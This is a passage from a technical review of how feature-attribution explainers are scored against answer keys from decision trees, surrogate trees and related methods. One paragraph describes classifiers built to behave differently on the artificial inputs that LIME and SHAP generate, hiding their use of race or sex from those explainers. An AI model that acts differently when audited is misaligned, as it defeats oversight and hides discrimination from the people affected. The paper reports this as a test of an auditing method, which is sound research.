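The answer keys in these studies differ even before anyone runs an explainer. Suppose the earlier alarm, which sounds if any detector goes off, has only two detectors, and both have gone off. On a tree, the decision path contains only the detector the tree tests first. Removing one detector at a time, as in the 2026 framework, gives both a score of 0, because the alarm still sounds. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each. If each detector is on half the time, the Shapley values are 1/8 each. The *WOMBAT* rule counts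 every occurrence of a motif, even though one would be enough, so it would include both detectors.

An explainer that names both detectors is correct by three of these standards, but it names one feature too many by the tree's standard and two too many by the removal test. Some of the reversals between studies may therefore depend more on how each researcher treats features that can substitute for each other than on the type of model.

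### Trees compared with the alternatives

| Source of the answer | Certainty | Data | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Exact for a given definition of importance | Real | A few splits to thousands | Very low |
| Linear, naive Bayes or additive model | Exact for a given definition of importance | Real or artificial | No interactions, or a limited number | Very low |
| Planted words | Inferred from at least 90% agreement | Real reviews with altered labels | Forests, boosted trees, neural networks | New training for every rule |
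| Boolean formula | Agreement on every possible input | Artificial | Small neural networks | Doubles with each added variable |
| Decision tree taught to a language model | Inferred from over 95% accuracy | Artificial records | Two billion parameters | Fine-tuning 720 models |
| Changing parts of a trained model's input | Exact for the effect of one change at a time | Artificial | Image network, time-series classifier, small network | Data with removable parts |
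| Weights set by hand | By design, checked on millions of cases | Real molecules | Graph networks with up to seven layers | Manual work for every rule |

Trees and linear models are the only sources here that give an exact answer on ordinary data with little work. A researcher can fit a hundred trees in an afternoon. *WOMBAT* used only 14 of 1,655 suitable chemical patterns because each network took so much work to construct and validate.

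The alternatives use more complex models than trees, but are less realistic or have less certain answers. *Pando* uses by far the largest models, but its records are artificial and its rules are small trees. The hand-built networks work on real molecules and have exact answers, but training would not produce their weights, and the researchers don't claim that the failures they found are common in trained networks. No source in the table combines real data, a large model trained in the ordinary way, and an indisputable answer.

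### Which rankings survive

The most important result for tests on trees is the greedy method's reversal, because it failed on trees in two separate studies yet did well on most of the opaque models in one of them. This goes against the argument in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* that an explainer that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to do well on a complex one, and against a similar argument by Carmichael and Scheirer. A failure on trees still counts against a method that is supposed to work on any model, but it is weaker evidence about how the method would do on a particular neural network.

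Neither LIME nor SHAP consistently ranks higher. SHAP does better on trees and on additive models after conversion, LIME does better on linear models when the coefficients are treated as the correct explanation, and studies disagree about naive Bayes. Shapley methods also ranked near the top on the molecular networks but near the bottom on the Boolean ones. Both sets of networks followed their rules perfectly, so poor training can't explain the difference.

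Some results for gradient methods are more consistent across tests. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare an input with a blank one, scored almost the same on the Boolean networks, the silhouettes and the tabular data. Integrated Gradients scored higher than the plain gradient on Boolean formulas of every size and on the molecular networks with the smooth "or". The two tied on the molecular networks that used the maximum as the "or". The plain gradient scored much higher only on the tabular data, where the answer key was almost a gradient.

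A direct test on a tree could not have revealed any of this, because a tree's output is flat between thresholds. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and provides no information to methods that rely on gradients.

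## Can a tree fitted to the same data serve as the answer key for a different model?

A direct test gives correct answers about a tree, but the bank wants to check explanations of its neural network. With a transferred reference, a researcher trains a pruned tree on the same loan records as the network, then marks explanations of the network against the tree's features. The argument for doing this runs:

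1. The tree predicts repayment using a set of features, S.
2. The network predicts repayment about as well as the tree does.
3. Therefore the network uses S.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because both premises can be true of a network that uses nothing in S. The argument also needs the premise that every model that predicts about this well uses S. Researchers who rely on the argument seldom state that premise, and there is considerable evidence that it is often false.

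### Two records of the same income

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 past borrowers. The bank has the income each borrower declared (x1) and the income on their bank statements (x2), and sorts both into low and high. The two records agree for 98% of borrowers:

| Declared income (x1) | Statement income (x2) | Borrowers | Repaid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 490 | 49 | 441 |
| low | high | 10 | 4 | 6 |
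| high | low | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| high | high | 490 | 441 | 49 |

Predicting from x1 alone misclassifies 106 borrowers, and predicting from x2 alone misclassifies 110. A split on x1 lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.190, and a split on x2 lowers it to 0.196, so the tree splits on x1. A second split on x2 would not change any predicted label, so pruning removes it, leaving x1 as the only feature in the reference set.

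Now suppose the network relies entirely on x2. It labels 890 borrowers correctly, the tree labels 894 correctly, and the two give the same label to 980. Most people would say the two models perform equally well. Yet when scored against the tree, an explainer that correctly reports x2 gets 0 for both recall and precision, while an explainer that reports x1, which the network ignores, gets 1 for both. A rejected applicant who believed the second explainer would correct their declared income and be rejected again.

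The tree's choice between x1 and x2 depended on the 20 borrowers for whom the two incomes predict different labels. x1 gives the right label for 12 of them and x2 for the other eight. If three of those 12 loans had ended differently, the tree would have split on x2, and the explainers would have swapped scores even though the network and both explanations stayed the same.

A researcher can use the same 20 borrowers to see what the network does, because its label follows x2 for every one of them. But this check examines the network directly, so the researcher no longer needs the tree.

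### The Rashomon effect

In statistics, many different models often have about the same error but differ in which variables appear important. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) named this situation after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

His simplest example is a linear regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting models have an error within 1% of the lowest. He gives three equations as an illustration. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. If the first equation were the answer key, a perfect explanation of the second would score 0 and one of the third would score 0.2.

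Breiman found the same effect in trees and in neural networks. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

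Even a perfectly stable tree can be the wrong answer key for a network. If a bank trains its network twice and the two versions rely on different features, one tree can't be right for both.

### When the tree predicts worse

The second premise, that the two models predict about equally well, often fails too. Breiman compared single trees with random forests on data that neither had seen in training. These are some of the error rates:

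| Data | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass fragments | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

A neural network designed for the handwritten digits had an error rate of 5.1%, less than a third of the tree's. A model that predicts so much better must be using information in the image that the tree misses. It may use other pixels or use the same pixels in a more detailed way, but we can't tell which from the error rates. Limiting the tree to a size that people can read would probably widen the gap.

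The diabetes data meet the second premise, since the two error rates differ by about one percentage point. That makes a transferred reference more reasonable there than for the digits, but it doesn't solve the problem of x1 and x2.

### How much must a good model rely on a feature?

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the Rashomon effect into something a researcher can measure. They start with one model's reliance on a feature. Scramble that feature by swapping its values between cases, so that it no longer carries any information about the outcome, and see how much the model's error grows:

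$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{error of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error.

The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a chosen benchmark model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the models in this set.

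In the income example, scrambling x1 raises the tree's error from 0.106 to 0.5, so the tree's reliance on x1 is 4.7. The network's reliance on x1 is 1. If we accept models with an error up to 0.4 percentage points above the tree's, the range for x1 runs from 1 to at least 4.7. A good model can therefore do without x1, although x1 would have seemed essential from the tree alone.

Fisher and colleagues point out that correlated features produce wide ranges like this one. They also define a conditional version, which scrambles x1 only among borrowers with the same x2 and so measures the information that only x1 provides. The tree's reliance on x1 drops to about 1.2 by that measure. The tree still uses only x1, so a low conditional score shows that a feature is replaceable and doesn't mean that the model ignores it.

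The researchers mainly applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary program they could not inspect, which US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they studied a flexible class of models that predict the COMPAS score. Among the models that predicted it well, reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61, while reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. They concluded that race and sex play at most a modest part in the score.

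The two ranges don't overlap, although their 95% confidence intervals do slightly (1.62 to 3.96, and 1.00 to 1.73). This is also better evidence than a transferred reference would provide, because these models predicted the COMPAS score itself, not whether the defendants reoffended. Fisher and colleagues still had to assume, as they acknowledge, that their class contains at least one well-performing model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does.

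They tested what happens when an assumption of this kind is wrong by fitting linear models to increasingly curved relationships. The ranges contained the true reliance as often as they should when the curvature was moderate or less, but too rarely when it was greater. More data generally made the failures worse, because the estimates became more precise without becoming more accurate. A researcher who transfers features from a small tree to a neural network makes a stronger assumption, because they rely on one model instead of a whole class.

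### Trees that disagree with each other

If the features in a tree were those that any good model must use, then trees fitted to slightly different samples should at least agree with each other. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, measured this on six medical datasets. They trained many trees on random resamples of each dataset, with various limits on size, and recorded which feature each tree tested first:

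| Data | Patients | Features available | Most common first split | Share of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | Largest perimeter of the cell nuclei | 39% |
| Sarcoma | 930 | 17 | Tumour grade | 47% |
| Thrombosis after vein treatment | 21,549 | 35 | Share of red cells in the blood | 60% |
| Heart valve replacement | 2,148 | 42 | Conduction defect | 63% |
| Balloon treatment for severe bleeding | 10,000 | 30 | Pulse rate | 81% |
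| Spleen injury | 35,954 | 41 | Glasgow Coma Scale | 100% |

The first split matters most for a reference set because it is on every patient's decision path. On the breast cancer data, the second most common choice of first feature accounted for 22% of the trees, so two trees picked at random would test the same feature first only 20% to 28% of the time. Many features in those data are near copies of each other, such as the perimeter and the area of the same nuclei, so the situation in the income example also occurs with real patients.

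The trees agree least on the two smallest datasets and most on the largest. Thrombosis is the exception, with only 60% agreement despite having more than 21,000 patients. But under 2% of those patients developed a clot, so the trees had only about 340 cases to learn from. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) also found that trees became more stable as the sample grew, for all three algorithms it compared.

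Choosing a tree's size by cross-validation doesn't make its features stable. In an illustration by Bertsimas and Digalakis, a cross-validated tree grown on half of the training data split on five different features, and one grown on all the data split on two. A perfect explanation of the second tree could recover at most two of the first tree's five features.

One proposal is to grow many trees and select the one that closely resembles the others. Compared with selecting the most accurate tree, this improved stability by 38% on the proposal's own measure but lowered predictive performance by 4.6%. The important features hardly became more consistent, however. Across ten random divisions of the data, an average of 7.7 different features appeared in the top three of the most accurate trees, compared with 7.3 for the most stable trees. Full agreement would give three. The stability measure compares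 whole trees, including thresholds and predicted labels, so it can improve considerably while the list of important features varies almost as much as before.

### Features with more chances to look useful

Resampling reveals errors that vary from one tree to the next, but not errors that all the trees share. The standard way of growing trees produces a shared error because it compares features by their best possible split, which gives a feature that can be split in many ways more chances to score well by luck.

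Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, explain that a feature with two categories can be split in only one way, while one with four can be split in seven. A feature with 20 categories can be split in 524,287 ways. In one simulation, they used rpart to grow trees from five features that had nothing to do with the outcome. An unbiased program would have picked each feature equally often, but rpart picked those with more possible splits much more often.

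Suppose a bank has 120 borrowers spread evenly over 20 districts, and the district has no connection with repayment. Among the six borrowers in each district, the more common outcome accounts for about 66% on average, just by chance. A tree can therefore get about 66% of its training cases right by putting the districts where most people happened to repay on one side of a split and the rest on the other. If the bank also has a yes-or-no feature that is related to repayment, with 60% repaying in one group and 40% in the other, a split on that feature gets only about 60% right, so the tree will usually split on the district instead.

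Cross-validation would probably show that the district split predicts nothing, and pruning would then remove it along with everything below it. But pruning can't replace it with the useful feature, so the reference set may end up empty even though one feature matters.

Strobl and colleagues tested random forests, whose individual trees have the same bias. In their second simulation, only the two-category feature affected the outcome. When the chance of the outcome was 40% in one category and 60% in the other, a standard forest ranked this feature first in 40% to 50% of runs, depending on the settings. A forest whose trees choose features by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories did so in 65% to 73%. With a stronger effect (30% against 70%), the standard forest ranked the feature first in 92% to 96% of runs and the other forest in about 99%, so the bias does most harm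 to features with weak effects.

Correlation between features causes another shared error. In the prostate cancer example, the single tree omitted the Gleason grade because it used a similar measure instead. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008), however, reports that the trees in a forest tend to select correlated features, which inflates the importance of those features. Replacing a tree with a forest to get a steadier answer key may therefore add surplus features to the key instead of leaving some out.

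Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct impurity-based scores for the number of possible splits, with a method almost as fast as the uncorrected one. A researcher who wants a transferred reference should use such a correction or an unbiased tree. Either gives a fairer account of which features predict the outcome, but the remedy is partial because the network may still use other features.

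### What a wrong reference set does to the scores

Let $T$ be the features the tree uses and $N$ the features the network uses. A perfect explanation of the network names exactly $N$, so its scores against the tree are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N|}{|T|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap N|}{|N|}$$

These figures measure how much the two models have in common. Even a perfect explanation of the network loses recall when the tree uses a feature that the network doesn't, and loses precision when the network uses a feature that the tree doesn't.

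Suppose the network uses features a, b, c, d and e, and the tree uses a, b, c and f. The table gives the F1 that four explanations deserve, and the F1 they would get from the transferred reference:

| Explanation | F1 against the network | F1 against the tree |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| a, b, c | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| a, b, c, f | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| d, e | 0.57 | 0.00 |

Scoring against the tree ranks the first three explanations in exactly the wrong order, even though the tree and the network share three features. Explainers score higher when they name features the tree uses and lower when they name features only the network uses. Testing more applicants would not help, because the resulting errors all go in the same direction and so don't average out.

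A researcher could include, as a control, a program that doesn't use the network and just lists the features most closely associated with repayment in the data. It would probably score very well against a transferred reference, since a tree selects its features in much the same way. If the program scores about as well as LIME or SHAP, the test isn't measuring whether those methods explain the network.

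### One ideal explanation for every model

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to answer keys of this kind in general. Suppose a bank has several equally accurate models and wants to know which ones use race. Explanations are useful for this only if they differ when the models differ. But if a test has a single ideal explanation for each applicant, an explainer scores best by giving the same explanation for every model, which hides the differences the bank is looking for.

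This objection applies fully to a transferred reference, because the tree's features stay the same whichever network the researcher studies. It doesn't apply to a direct test, where a different tree has a different reference set.

Their worked example supports a narrower point, that the measures of agreement they consider are flawed because they use only the order and signs of feature scores. The example uses linear models with two features and takes each model's own coefficients as its ideal explanation. For a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets full marks on all of these measures. The same explanations would get full marks for coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The earlier, longer version of the argument, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, adds more extreme cases, such as 0.99 and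 0.01. Comparing the sizes of the scores would fix the flaw without giving up the answer key.

Rawal and colleagues recommend AXE, the method they proposed in their 2025 paper for scoring explanations without an answer key. AXE finds the real cases most similar to the case being explained, using only the features that the explanation ranks highest. It then checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained.

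One test of AXE used models built to deceive the explainers LIME and SHAP. Each model based its decisions about real people on race or sex, but switched to a harmless feature when it received the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so that the explainer would attribute its decisions to the harmless feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten combinations of dataset and deception. Two older measures alter the features and check how the output changes; one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

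This is a good result against a real form of cheating, but the test was easier than the income example. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each named a single feature. The false features also predicted the models' outputs poorly, with AXE scores between 0.68 and 0.77, while the true ones scored at least 0.95. If an explainer wrongly named x1 for the network that uses x2, AXE would score it about 0.98 and the right answer 1.00. That ranks them correctly, but noise could easily hide such a small gap.

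The experiment also did not include any measures that compare explanations with an answer key, so it does not show that AXE beats them. The researchers could tell that AXE was right only because they had built the models and knew which feature each one used.

### Transparent and opaque models on the same data

The obvious way to test the transferred reference is to train a tree and an opaque model on each of many datasets, establish independently which features the opaque model uses, and count how many of those features the tree also uses. The closest studies don't measure this overlap.

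In *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa trained decision trees and a range of opaque classifiers on six public datasets. They used three explainers to turn the opaque models' predictions into if-then rules, then compared how well those rules and the trees predicted the true labels. The trees did better on three of the simpler datasets. The rules from Anchor, the best of the explainers, did slightly better on two others and much better on data about Titanic survivors.

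None of this shows whether the rules and the trees used the same features, since rules with different features can predict equally well. Kuk and colleagues explicitly distinguish explaining a model to find its faults from using a model to learn about the world, and they chose to study the second. Comparing an opaque model's rules with a tree makes sense for that purpose. On the breast cancer and wine data, the quality of Anchor's rules depended heavily on which opaque model was being explained, though this may be because some of those models were much less accurate than others.

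In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell ranked the features of logistic regressions, additive models, random forests and boosted trees on 25 datasets, and repeated this on 200 random resamples. The rankings became more consistent as the models became more accurate. This gives some support to using a tree as the reference for a different model, because models have less room to disagree when each produces the same ranking every time.

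But Liu and Udell compared each method only with itself across resamples. A logistic regression could put income first in every resample while a boosted tree always put age first, and both would look perfectly consistent. They also lowered the models' accuracy by giving them less training data, so the improvement may come from the amount of data as much as from accuracy.

More data can make a tree look like a better reference for another model than it is. With 1,000 borrowers, about four in five trees grown on random resamples of the income data would split on x1, and the rest on x2. With 100,000 borrowers in the same proportions, practically all would split on x1. The trees would then agree with each other, but a network could still use x2 and lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

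The published uses of the transferred reference mentioned at the start therefore look weaker. The scores from the 2020 copula-based technique matched a random forest's, but so would the scores from any technique that only detected which features predict the outcome. In the Bologna student project, if the models rely on different features, the explanations of the model least like the baseline will score lowest, however accurate those explanations are.

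Some researchers choose not to use one model's answer key for another. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* applied seven explainers to logistic regressions and neural networks trained on the same four datasets. It used the logistic regressions' coefficients as an answer key only for the logistic regressions, and treated the neural networks as having no known correct explanation.

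### What the tree can still show

If a tree predicts well, its features are sufficient for that level of accuracy. For example, if a lender defends using postcodes by claiming that nobody could predict repayment without them, an equally accurate tree that doesn't use postcodes refutes that claim. But the tree doesn't show that the lender's network ignores postcodes.

Agreement among many good models is better evidence than one tree. If every model in a broad class has to rely on a feature to predict well, then a network that predicts well probably relies on it too, and we should be suspicious of an explainer that never includes it. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, came first in every spleen injury tree. It would be surprising if a good network didn't use it, although the trees were grown by the same greedy method, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.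 The evidence would be stronger if linear models and boosted trees also did much worse without it.

Counting how often each feature appears can mislead. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) warns that when features are correlated, whether one enters a model may depend on whether another does. If x1 and x2 were equally good, each would appear in about half of the resampled trees. A researcher who kept only features that appeared in at least 60% of the trees would drop both, although every tree used one or the other. It is better to identify features that replace each other and count each such group as one.

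Grouping also makes the scoring fairer. If x1 and x2 count together as "income", the explainer that correctly named x2 gets full marks, and so does the one that wrongly named x1. That error may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether income mattered, but it would mislead an applicant who needs to know which record to correct.

A disagreement between an explainer and a tree is still worth investigating. The explainer may be wrong, or the network may be using a substitute for one of the tree's features, or something the tree doesn't capture. The researcher can use the tree to help choose which features to test, then find cases where the two candidate features disagree, as they did for 20 of the borrowers, and judge the explanation by which one the network's output follows.

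### When the inference holds

A tree can serve as the answer key for a network if the two give the same output for every possible input, because changing a feature then affects one exactly when it affects the other. Researchers can check every input when there are few enough, as with the Boolean networks that had only 4,096. With ordinary data they can check only the cases they have, which doesn't show that the models agree on all the others.

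Even complete agreement doesn't justify using the decision path as the reference, because two models with identical outputs can have different paths, as Dana's two trees did. A reference that depends only on the outputs, such as the minimal sufficient sets, is the same for both models.

Without complete agreement, recall is a fair score only if the network uses every feature in the reference set. We have reason to believe it does if all models that predict as well as the network rely on each of those features, and if the network is similar enough to the models we examined. Precision is fair only if the network uses no features outside the reference set, which is much harder to establish because a network can give some weight to a redundant or useless feature with almost no loss of accuracy. A researcher who still wants to use a transferred reference should therefore trust recall more than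 precision, and should not report an F1 score, which combines the two.

A researcher can quickly check whether recall could be fair by deleting one of the tree's features from the data, growing and pruning a new tree, and comparing the two trees' errors on fresh cases. Fisher and colleagues calculate a ratio of this kind, which they call algorithm reliance. In the income example, deleting x1 produces a tree that splits on x2 and makes only four more errors per 1,000 cases, so an accurate network might not use x1. If the error rises sharply, the feature is much harder to replace, at least for trees. The researcher should then retrain the network without the feature too, since a network may recover the missing information from a combination of features that a small tree can't exploit.

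## Does fitting the tree to the opaque model's outputs give a better answer key?

The tree in the income example split on declared income (x1) because it was fitted to repayment records, while the network relied on statement income (x2). Suppose the researcher instead has the network label the same 1,000 borrowers and fits a new tree to those labels. A split on x2 separates the two labels perfectly, whereas a split on x1 leaves 2% of each group with the other label, an impurity of 0.039. The new tree therefore splits on x2, and an explainer that correctly names x2 receives the full score.

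A surrogate tree can therefore succeed where a transferred reference fails. But it only learns to copy the network's outputs, so how much it reveals about the network's features depends on which inputs the researcher gives the network to label.

### Querying the network

To build a surrogate tree, the researcher runs the opaque model on real or artificial inputs and uses its outputs as labels. They then grow and prune a tree on the labelled inputs and measure agreement, the share of held-out inputs to which the tree and the model give the same label.

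*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) fits a tree to a neural network's outputs using an algorithm called Trepan. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides the remaining cases. Trepan therefore generates more cases and uses the network to label them. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the splits already made, until it has at least 1,000 cases for the next split. It first expands the branch where further splitting could most reduce the tree's disagreement with the network. It stops at 15 splits, or earlier if every leaf almost certainly contains a single class.

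These are the results on held-out cases, with trees from C4.5, a standard program, for comparison:

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy (fitted to true labels) | Trepan accuracy | Trepan agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

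Craven and Shavlik call these close approximations, which seems fair for the heart disease and voting data. On the promoter data, however, the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. The tree and network agreed on 85.7% of cases, but two classifiers with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 80.5%, so this is weak evidence that the tree describes the network.

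Trepan's splits are also poorly suited to building a reference set. A single split can require that at least some number of its conditions hold, such as two out of three. The heart disease trees averaged 11.8 splits but 20.8 conditions, on data with only 13 features. A reference set taken from such a tree could include nearly every feature, which would make it little use for detecting explanations that include too many.

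### A more realistic source of inputs

Trepan draws each feature separately, so it can generate implausible cases, such as a six-year-old with a pension. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the training data as a set of overlapping clusters. To generate a case, their algorithm picks a cluster and then draws each feature from a bell curve around that cluster's average. Features are independent within a cluster but can still be correlated across the whole sample. For each split, the algorithm draws new cases directly from the region of inputs that lead to that split, so deep splits get as much data as shallow ones.

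They compared their trees with those from CART, the standard method from the 1984 book on trees. Agreement here is an F1 score over cases, not features:

| Data | Opaque model | Agreement, their tree | Agreement, CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
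| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Their method did better every time, although some of the gains are tiny.

For an answer key, it matters more whether each extraction produces the same features. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one random forest for diabetes risk. With 2,000 invented cases per split, 52% of corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold, and with 20,000, 67% did. The lists of features may agree better than this, because a node counts as different even if only its threshold changed. Still, the forest was the same throughout, so any change in the features came from the sampling.

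Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, attack this problem directly. Before accepting a split, their algorithm estimates the chance that a fresh sample would favour another one, and keeps querying the model until that chance is small. If $\Delta$ is the gap in Gini impurity between the two best splits and $\sigma^2$ measures how much that gap varies from case to case, the number of cases needed is roughly

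$$n\approx\frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $z$ depends on the risk the researcher will accept. Halving the gap quadruples the sample. For nearly tied splits the number becomes so large that the algorithm gives up at a preset limit and takes whichever split is ahead. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many published surrogate trees owe part of their structure to the particular sample. They consider this tolerable if the tree replaces the model, since the tree then really does make the predictions, but not if it is supposed to explain the model.

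### Perfect agreement with the wrong feature

Now suppose the two income records match for all 1,000 borrowers, 500 low and 500 high, and the network still uses only x2. A tree that splits on x1 and a tree that splits on x2 both agree with the network on every borrower, including any the researcher holds out. The two splits give equal impurity, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which feature enters the reference set. Adding more borrowers with matching records would not break the tie.

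If the researcher invents borrowers by drawing x1 and x2 independently, about half of them will have one low income and one high. The x1 tree then agrees with the network only half the time, while the x2 tree still agrees every time, so a tree fitted to this sample splits on x2.

Whether a published algorithm would find this out depends on its details. Trepan counts the training cases towards its 1,000, so with 1,000 borrowers it could make the first split without inventing any more. Sampling from the Gaussian mixture might also barely separate the two features. Suppose the mixture has a low-income cluster around £15,000 and a high-income one around £45,000, each with a standard deviation of £5,000, and the network's threshold is £30,000. Only about three invented borrowers in 1,000 would then have incomes on opposite sides of the threshold. Those few may be enough to determine which feature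 the tree chooses, since the network's labels contain no noise, but they're weak evidence on which to base an answer key. Bastani and colleagues prove that their trees converge as the sample grows, but they assume that no two splits are exactly tied, and the guarantee covers the tree's predictions, not its list of features.

Fitting the tree to unusual invented cases can also make it misleading about real ones. Suppose the network also refuses anyone whose two records conflict. No real borrower triggers this rule, but half of the invented borrowers whose records are drawn independently would, so the rule would dominate the tree. The tree would then describe the network accurately but mislead readers about why it refused any actual applicant. Researchers should therefore report how often the tree agrees with the network separately for real and invented inputs, and say which kind the reference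 set is meant to describe.

### A larger complexity budget

Measuring agreement with the model also changes which tree cross-validation selects. Suppose a network labels every borrower exactly as the four-leaf tree does. On the true repayment records, the one-standard-error rule chose the two-leaf tree, which left only x1 in the reference set. Measured against the network's labels, the four-leaf tree makes no errors and the two-leaf tree makes ten errors per 100 borrowers. If cross-validation gives similar figures, the rule selects the four-leaf tree, and the reference set correctly becomes x1, x3 and x4.

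Using the opaque model to label many more cases also weakens the rule's preference for small trees, because the standard error of a 0.10 error rate falls from 0.03 with 100 cases to 0.003 with 10,000. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, point out that enough generated data eliminates overfitting. Researchers therefore have to cap the tree's size by hand, as with Trepan's limit of 15 splits. It would be sensible to publish the tree's agreement with the model at several sizes, so that readers can see how much of the model the cap leaves out.

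Zhou and colleagues offer a stopping rule for one kind of opaque model, the random forest. Their test estimates how much a forest's predictions would vary if it were trained on different data, and splits a leaf further only if the predictions inside it vary by more than that. They found that trees of the usual depths were simpler than the forests' reliable patterns. The rule is better suited to learning about the world than to building an answer key. If a forest has learned a quirk of its training data, a faithful explanation should include that quirk, but it will be marked wrong if the tree used as the answer key leaves the quirk out.

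### A surrogate that predicts well and explains badly

An obvious way to check a surrogate is to build one for a transparent model and see whether it recovers the right features. The closest thing to this check is Velmurugan and colleagues' test of ACV, the explainer that copies a model with a random forest. They call the forest's external fidelity relatively high, without giving a figure, but conclude that it did not translate into internal fidelity.

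ACV did even worse on linear regressions than on decision trees. Averaged over seven datasets, its precision was 0.12 and its recall 0.11. Its feature ranking had an average correlation of 0.02 with the ranking by coefficient. On three of the seven datasets, it found none of the features with the largest coefficients.

Part of the reason may be that ACV doesn't generate new cases, so it can't separate features that always occur together. It also searches only the ten features that the forest uses most often, although some of these datasets have more than 50.

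The result doesn't prove that the forest relied on the wrong features, because nobody compared the forest with the original model. As with the decision trees, ACV's sufficient sets can differ from the reference set without being wrong. A cleaner experiment would fit a surrogate tree to each of the 35 transparent models and compare the tree's features directly with the model's. It would take little computing time and show how much agreement a researcher should require before trusting the tree's features.

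### Trees for one prediction at a time

A small tree can't copy a large network everywhere, but it may copy it well near a single input. *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces LIME's linear model with a decision tree. Like LIME, it alters the input many times, then fits regression trees to the opaque model's outputs. It selects a tree depth between 2 and 10 by cross-validated agreement with the opaque model.

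This raised the average $R^2$ by 0.32 over LIME on random forests for eight tabular datasets, and from 0.17 to 0.99 for one class of iris flowers. But these figures measure agreement on the altered copies, and they depend heavily on how the copies are made. On the diabetes data, a plain linear model reached 0.73 with LIME's copies and 0.94 with those from CALIME, a variant that tries to preserve causal relationships between features. The 0.94 is higher than the score of any version of Tilia on that dataset, although the paper reports that Tilia scored best for all 21 classes.

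Li and colleagues also tested whether better agreement leads to better features. They trained a decision tree and a logistic regression on book reviews and counted how many of each model's ten most important words an explainer recovered. They report a strong correlation between agreement and recovery. But on the decision tree, LIME and a version of Tilia that combines ten runs tied for the best recovery, 96.67%, even though LIME's $R^2$ was only 0.53 and Tilia's was almost 1. The answer key was also loose. It used the model's most important words overall, so an explainer could get credit for a word that the tree never tested in the review being explained.

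Agreement can even become perfect without any change to the features. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) explains an image classifier by hiding segments of a picture and fitting a surrogate tree. The algorithm deepens the tree until it reaches a level of agreement the user has set. For each leaf, it then finds the version of the picture with the fewest hidden segments that ends up there, runs the classifier on it, and replaces the leaf's value with the result. Sokol and Flach call this perfect fidelity for explanations read off the tree's structure. But a picture with 11 segments has 2,048 versions, and a tree with eight leaves is certain to be exact for only eight of them. Replacing the leaf values also doesn't change any of the splits, so the reference set is no better than before.

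### When the explainer and the answer key share their mistakes

LIME is itself a surrogate, fitted to the model's outputs on altered inputs. If a researcher grades it against a tree fitted to the same altered inputs, anything misleading about those inputs affects both.

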